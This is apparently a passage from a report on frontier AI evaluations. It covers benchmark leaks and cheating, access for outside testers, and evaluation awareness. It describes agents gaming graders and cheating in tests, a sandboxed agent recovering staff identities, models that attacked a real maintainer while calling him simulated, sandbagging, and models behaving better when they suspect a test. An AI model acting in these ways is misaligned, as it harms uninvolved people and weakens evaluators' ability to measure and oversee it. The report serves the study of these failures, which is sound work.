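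Agents-A1 answered almost half of the affected questions correctly without the leak, so a void score is not evidence that the model lacks the ability either. As with Scale AI's earlier result, some of the drop may come from losing access to legitimate pages.

Voiding every run in which the agent comes across a benchmark's website would go too far. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, the agent scored higher on questions for which it had come across the benchmark's page on four benchmarks, but lower on two. Finding only part of a question's context didn't reliably help either. Scores rose sharply when the agent found the answer to a question online, to 100% on the affected questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 74% on those from the medical benchmark MedXpertQA.

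Isolating the test machine doesn't remove what a model already knows. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of the BrowseComp questions with no web pages or files, while a group of smaller open models averaged 1.5%. A model may have learned the answers from ordinary training text or from copies of the test. Either way, a high score wouldn't show that it can search. Testers need new, unpublished tasks to keep models from answering from memory. Terminal-Bench dropped two tasks from version 4.0 because their solutions had become public.

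### Cheating that isolation doesn't stop

The web searches that CAISI found in at least 0.3% of Cybench runs are examples of solution contamination, in which a model gets improper access to the answer. CAISI's largest figure came from grader gaming, in which a model passes the automatic scoring without doing the intended task. In at least 4.8% of runs on an internal hacking test, an agent crashed the target server with a generic attack instead of using the flaw the test was about. A sealed network would not have prevented this, because the agent attacked a permitted target, so the scorer has to check how the server failed.

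More recent models often try to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, used a second model to read the records of AISI's hacking tests and found that every model checked had tried to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. This figure isn't comparable with CAISI's, because an attempt raises the score only if it works and nobody notices. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat.

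Testers can't settle which successes to count by asking the model afterwards, because the models didn't reliably admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half of the time. Their written reasoning often left it out too. AISI therefore also has people read the records before it publishes a score, and to its knowledge no successful cheating remains in its published results. Reading them takes time that testers may not have before a release.

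METR (2026) found that this step made a large difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's measured ability on software tasks. METR's time horizons use a 50% success rate.

| How METR counted the runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

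The estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, and METR doesn't consider any of them robust. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly. Leaving it out assumes that the tasks on which models cheat are like the others, but METR lost its data on several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting it as a success gives credit for a void result. It is better to close the loophole and run the task again, as Pang and colleagues did, though that takes more time and testers must first find the loophole.

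### What outside evaluators can see

Developers also impose restrictions on independent testers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limited access weakens these testers' findings. Most cannot see the model's internal workings and get little information about how the developer trained and tested it. They also usually have days instead of weeks. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

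Each limit makes false negatives more likely. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 50 attempts. A tester who can make only 20 attempts has a 67% chance of never seeing it. If the developer shares the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, the tester can calculate the chance of that exact answer directly. A tester with little time also has fewer chances to repair a broken task and run it again. False positives can also increase, because a hurried tester may not notice that a success came from a leak.

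Wider access has its own risks. According to Charnock and colleagues, word probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and design, and a malicious tester could use a version that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. Testers who work for several developers may carry knowledge from one to another. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort such risks into seven categories, including model theft, stolen credentials and access that lasts too long. Their report for the defence think tank RUSI, which Google supported, matches the risks to six types of access and recommends familiar controls, such as giving each tester only the access a test needs and ending it on a set date. The severity ratings come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, not from measured losses. The categories mainly cover what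 people might do to a model or with it, but two months after the report appeared, models in outside testers' environments were themselves harming people unconnected with the tests.

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels and match them to the standards for "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
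|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and replies | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Some internal data, such as word probabilities | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Full access, including further training | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The access levels should make it easier to report what access a tester had, and a published score would be more informative with the level listed beside it. Choosing a level is harder because it depends on how capable the model is, which the test is supposed to measure. The choice could be based on the developer's own early results, but if those results missed an ability, the testers who might have caught the error would also have their access limited.

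Access to a model isn't always the main obstacle to measuring its ability. OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited written reasoning, but METR still couldn't get a robust score because the model exploited the tasks. METR relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR didn't change its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

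### Two scores and one threshold

Suppose a developer sets a danger threshold of 40% on 100 hacking tasks. Its new system solves 30% in a sealed environment and 45% with a full set of tools.

The 30% score shows roughly what the system can do with what it already knows. If the tasks are a fair sample of a larger set, the true rate in that setting is probably between 22% and 40%. The developer can't conclude from this score that the system is below the threshold for an attacker who has tools. A system may also perform below its ability when it detects signs of a test, which would make the sealed score even less reassuring.

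The 45% comes from conditions closer to an attacker's, so it should count for more in a release decision. However, with 100 tasks the true rate could be from 36% to 55%. With 400 tasks and the same 45%, the range would be about 40% to 50%, just clear of the threshold. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending only on which attempt they used.

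Now suppose a reviewer finds that 6 of the 45 successes used a downloaded solution.

| What the developer does with the six runs | Score | Against the 40% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as successes | 45 of 100, or 45% | Above |
| Leaves them out | 39 of 94, or 41.5% | Above |
| Counts them as failures | 39 of 100, or 39% | Below |
| Blocks the leak and repeats them, and the system solves 3 | 42 of 100, or 42% | Above |

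Only the last row measures what the developer wants to know, and its score is still close enough to the threshold that chance could decide which side it falls on. The developer would be wise to treat the system as dangerous, because strong filters on a harmless system usually do less harm than weak filters on a dangerous one. If the score is still rising with the reasoning budget, 42% also underestimates the system's ability.

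Developers who decide that a test with full tools is too risky to run can lower the threshold for the sealed test instead. If earlier systems gained 10 points from tools, developers should lower it by 10 points, to 30%. But that margin will be too small if newer systems gain more from tools, as they do from larger reasoning budgets. This system gained 12 points even after the repeated runs, so its sealed threshold should have been 28%.

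## How a system behaves when it suspects a test

A sandbox contains traces left by its builders, such as machine names, network settings and security certificates. A capable agent can work out from these traces that it is in a test, and it may then behave differently. When an agent recognizes a test, researchers call this "evaluation awareness", whether or not the agent mentions it.

### What an agent learned from inside a sandbox

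AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, published in April 2026, describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Staff put it in a sandbox on the institute's research platform and asked it to find out as much as it could about how and why it was there. At first they blocked all outside network access except through internal proxies that connected the agent to language models.

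The agent identified AISI from domain names in its network settings and certificates. It inferred an employee's full name from a username in the settings. It also identified the cloud provider and worked out how the platform handled its requests. A single request returned the names of more than a thousand models that AISI had fine-tuned (trained further for particular purposes), and the agent used them to build an accurate timeline of the institute's research themes.

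Staff hardened the sandbox after each round. They replaced real keys with dummy ones and added a proxy to hide addresses containing the institute's name, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information.

Because staff had told the agent to investigate, the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would do this while working on something else. But agents often read settings files when a command fails, so some would probably find the same clues by accident.

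AISI was concerned that an agent using outside services might pass on what it has learned, for example by including an employee's name in a request. It was also concerned that the agent might change its behaviour, because OpenClaw had combined the clues it found with what it already knew about AISI and concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation.

Removing clues such as names and research records from the sandbox does more to prevent leaks than to stop the agent from recognising a test. The agent can't leak a username that isn't there, but a machine with no history can itself look like a test, because computers in real use contain old files and half-finished work. Testers would have to invent these and make them consistent with each other. It therefore makes sense to remove names and research records first, and to assume that a strong agent may still recognise the test.

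### Two opposite errors

A model that recognises a test of its conduct may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which makes it look safer than it is. A model can also look more dangerous than it is, because it may do things to targets it thinks are simulated that it would not do to real people. If it is wrong about its targets, as in the incidents of 2026, it may hurt somebody.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measures "evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that testers are examining its conduct, separately from "simulation awareness", its recognition that its surroundings are simulated. A model can have one without the other. In a hacking exercise, for example, it may correctly conclude that the company it is attacking is fictional without suspecting that anyone is examining how it carries out the attack.

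Ability tests have a further problem, known as sandbagging: a model that recognises the test may deliberately do badly to appear less capable.

### Replaying the attack on the maintainer

As of August 2026, AISI did not know when the agent in its July test had realized that it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The agent's reasoning was inconsistent. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which the agent decided that GitHub was probably "genuinely real". It still treated the developers it found there as part of the exercise.

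Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI tested whether better information would have stopped Mythos 5 from submitting its malicious code to the open-source project. In long runs, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the submission, replaced misleading words such as "persona" and "sim" with neutral ones, and inserted up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then continued its task for up to 50 turns while another model simulated the results of its commands. In separate copies of the run, the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

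With about four facts added, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it attacked anyway. With all 16 facts added, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, so the true rate is at least 89% with 95% confidence.

The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues find it concerning that the instruction didn't always work, and with so few runs the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Still, the prohibition stopped most attacks, while 16 facts about the victim had stopped none. Opus 4.7 had likewise responded to a denial of permission but not to evidence that its target was real.

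Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm a real person. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear inconsistency between answers and actions in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model. It often argued that the project must be a planted target because it contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep such files. It sometimes cited dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic released the model in June 2026. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated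 reasoning", meaning reasoning that favours whatever conclusion makes it acceptable to continue the task.

These replays measure whether a model will stop an attack, but not whether it would start one. Every run began with a record of harmful actions already taken, and a model may simply continue the pattern in its record.

### Why newer models attacked less

AISI also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether models would start such attacks. Each began with a summary of failed attempts at the assigned task and gave the model a chance to plant malicious code in an outside party's software. AISI had used this test on GPT-6 Astra before the model's release, and reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that Astra attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models. Järviniemi and colleagues compared eight models.

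| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not | Runs in which it stated that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope | Under 10% |
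| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but probably for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that the attack would be hard to carry out, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might attack. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because it ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

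GPT-6 Astra's score is the hardest to interpret because the model usually concluded, correctly, that the results of its actions were made up by another model. It might have behaved differently on a real network, but its attacks still exceeded the limits of its task.

For the newer Anthropic models, the likely error is in the other direction, towards understating how often they would attack. They attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they recognised much more often that they were in a test of conduct. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, though when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of conduct 45% of the time.

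Suppose a model attacks in a share *m* of the runs in which it suspects nothing, never attacks when it suspects a test of its conduct, and suspects one in a share *q* of runs. Testers will then see attacks in

*m*(1 − *q*)

of the runs. If Opus 5 were as inclined to attack as Mythos 5, with *m* at about 60%, it would have to recognise the test in about 98% of runs to bring its score down to 1%. Mythos 5.1 would have to recognise it in 99.5%. Awareness would therefore have to be almost universal to explain the whole improvement, but it could easily explain part of it. If Opus 5 recognised the test in 90% of runs, its rate in the others would be 10%, ten times its score.

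Nobody knows the true value of *q*, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Adding more alignment tasks reduced biased reasoning in Anthropic's experiments, which is some evidence for training. AISI's researchers say they can't confidently credit better alignment while awareness has risen so much. Both explanations could be partly right, and the AISI test can't measure how much each contributed.

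### Separating belief from inclination

In July, Anthropic said its models had apparently attacked real systems because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that justified continuing.

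Clearer information should stop a model that attacks because it is mistaken about its surroundings, but if the model is inclined to finish the task by almost any means, the same information may only change the excuse it gives. Researchers have several ways to tell these cases apart, and each has weaknesses.

The most direct way to check whether a model can tell a real system from a test is to ask it separately. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its commands from the incident, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real system. The copies said yes for 79% of them. During the incident itself, the model clearly interpreted new evidence that way at only about 1% of its steps. It could evidently recognise the signs, but part of the difference may have been reasonable, because its instructions in the incident had said it had no internet access, and the fresh copies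 saw each result without that context.

Anthropic also interrupted the recorded run at many points to ask Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging this possibility peaked at about 88% shortly after the model decided to publish its malicious package, but was close to zero by the time it published. The share also rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. A single answer is therefore poor evidence of what a model believes, because the answer depends on when researchers ask, how they phrase the question and who the model thinks will read it.

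Researchers can rerun a transcript with one fact changed and watch what the model does, which doesn't require the model to report its beliefs honestly. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Anthropic added technical evidence that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% with or without the evidence.

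Mythos 5 did respond to a blunter statement. When the latest result included a line saying that the server was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish it. This seems to conflict with AISI's replays, where 16 facts made no difference. The results may differ because Anthropic put its line in the last thing the model had read, whereas AISI put its facts in a long summary. Mythos 5 also followed reminders about scope less often after a few more turns, which fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly.

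Like AISI's replays, these reruns can't show what the model would have done from the beginning. An edit that doesn't fit the rest of the transcript may also make the model suspicious.

Reading a model's internal activity avoids relying on what the model says about itself. Anthropic did this with a tool that turns the activity into a written description. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated at 234 steps, but at 44 of those steps the tool's description indicated that the surroundings were real. This may mean the model had doubts it didn't write down. However, the tool's descriptions sometimes contain fabrications, and Anthropic considers the evidence weak. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

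Anthropic's internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens investigating whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was not. It stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, but in reruns from that point it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, it always stopped. Its beliefs therefore affected its actions, but it was slow to correct mistaken ones.

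When researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised to access the real company's system, it wrongly said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had authorised it, it acknowledged every time that it had no authorisation.

### Comparing tests with real use

None of these methods shows how a model behaves when nobody is studying it, so testers also need evidence from real use. The July test offers a rough comparison because its agents were on the real internet. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%) in that test, and tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of simulated runs. GPT-5.6 Sol went out of scope in 3% of its runs in the July test, and tried to deliver malicious code in 7% of simulated runs.

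The simulation produced the same ranking but higher rates, even though it counted only one serious kind of action. The higher rates don't prove the models behaved worse because they suspected a simulation. Every simulated run began after several failures, when models are more likely to try forbidden routes, and a simulated website may be easier to abuse than a real one.

A model's claim to be in a simulation is also weak evidence that it is in one, because a model can make the same claim during real use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for simulation awareness in the company's internal use of a model. Suppose a model makes this claim in 0.76% of real sessions and 24% of tests, and one session in 1,000 is a test. In a million sessions, it would make the claim about 7,600 times in real work and 240 times in tests, so the claim would be true only about 3% of the time.

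The 24% and the one in 1,000 are only illustrations, but the model's claim to be in a simulation would be unreliable under many other assumptions, because real sessions greatly outnumber tests. A company therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour in a simulation just because the model labelled the situation as simulated. The same model may label real work that way and act on the label. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, which seems right even if the measured rate is too high.

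Evidence from real use has limits too. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 sessions, a reviewer would need to check about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Ordinary users also rarely ask a model to break into a network, so months of good behaviour in an office may reveal little about how it would behave in a hacking exercise. Testers can't run such an exercise on the open internet without putting strangers at risk again.

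### More realism or more candour

If a model can tell tests from real work, its good conduct in tests is much weaker evidence of how it behaves otherwise, since it may be behaving well only because it is being tested. Testers could respond by making their environments more convincing. AISI had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of its main replay results because the model recognised the simulation too often, and AISI is now working on more realistic simulations.

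Realistic imitations may make a model more likely to mistake real systems for simulated ones. Mythos 5 described the real internet as "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". When security companies' scanners installed its malicious package, it took them for scripted actors in the simulation. Nobody has shown that realistic tests cause such mistakes, but a model that has often encountered good imitations of the internet, or read about them, has more reason to doubt the real one.

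Testers could instead tell the model that it is in an exercise, name the machines it may attack, and say that everything else belongs to other people. This would make it harder for the model to argue that a real outsider is part of the test. A test of ability needs very little deception anyway, because skill at breaking into a server doesn't depend on believing that the company behind it is real. The main risk is sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms, but an agent that has just been given a hacking exercise has probably already guessed that it is being tested.

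Telling a model that it is being tested works less well when the test is of its conduct. The model then has an obvious reason to behave well, so a good result would be weak evidence of how it behaves otherwise. A bad result would still be strong evidence of a problem, because the model would have misbehaved despite knowing it was being watched.

It therefore seems best for testers to be candid with the model when they test its abilities, to make tests of its conduct realistic, and to run those realistic tests only in sealed simulations. A realistic test doesn't need false statements about the network, because testers can leave the subject out. When a test has live internet access, candour should take priority even if testers miss some bad behaviour as a result, because a model that is mistaken about its surroundings can hurt people who never agreed to take part.

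Developers could also tell a model in advance that some of its tasks will be tests, without saying which. This would give the model a reason to behave well in all of them, but it would also make it easier for the model to dismiss a real person as part of a test. The notice should therefore tell the model to treat every person and system as real unless its instructions specifically name them as part of an exercise.
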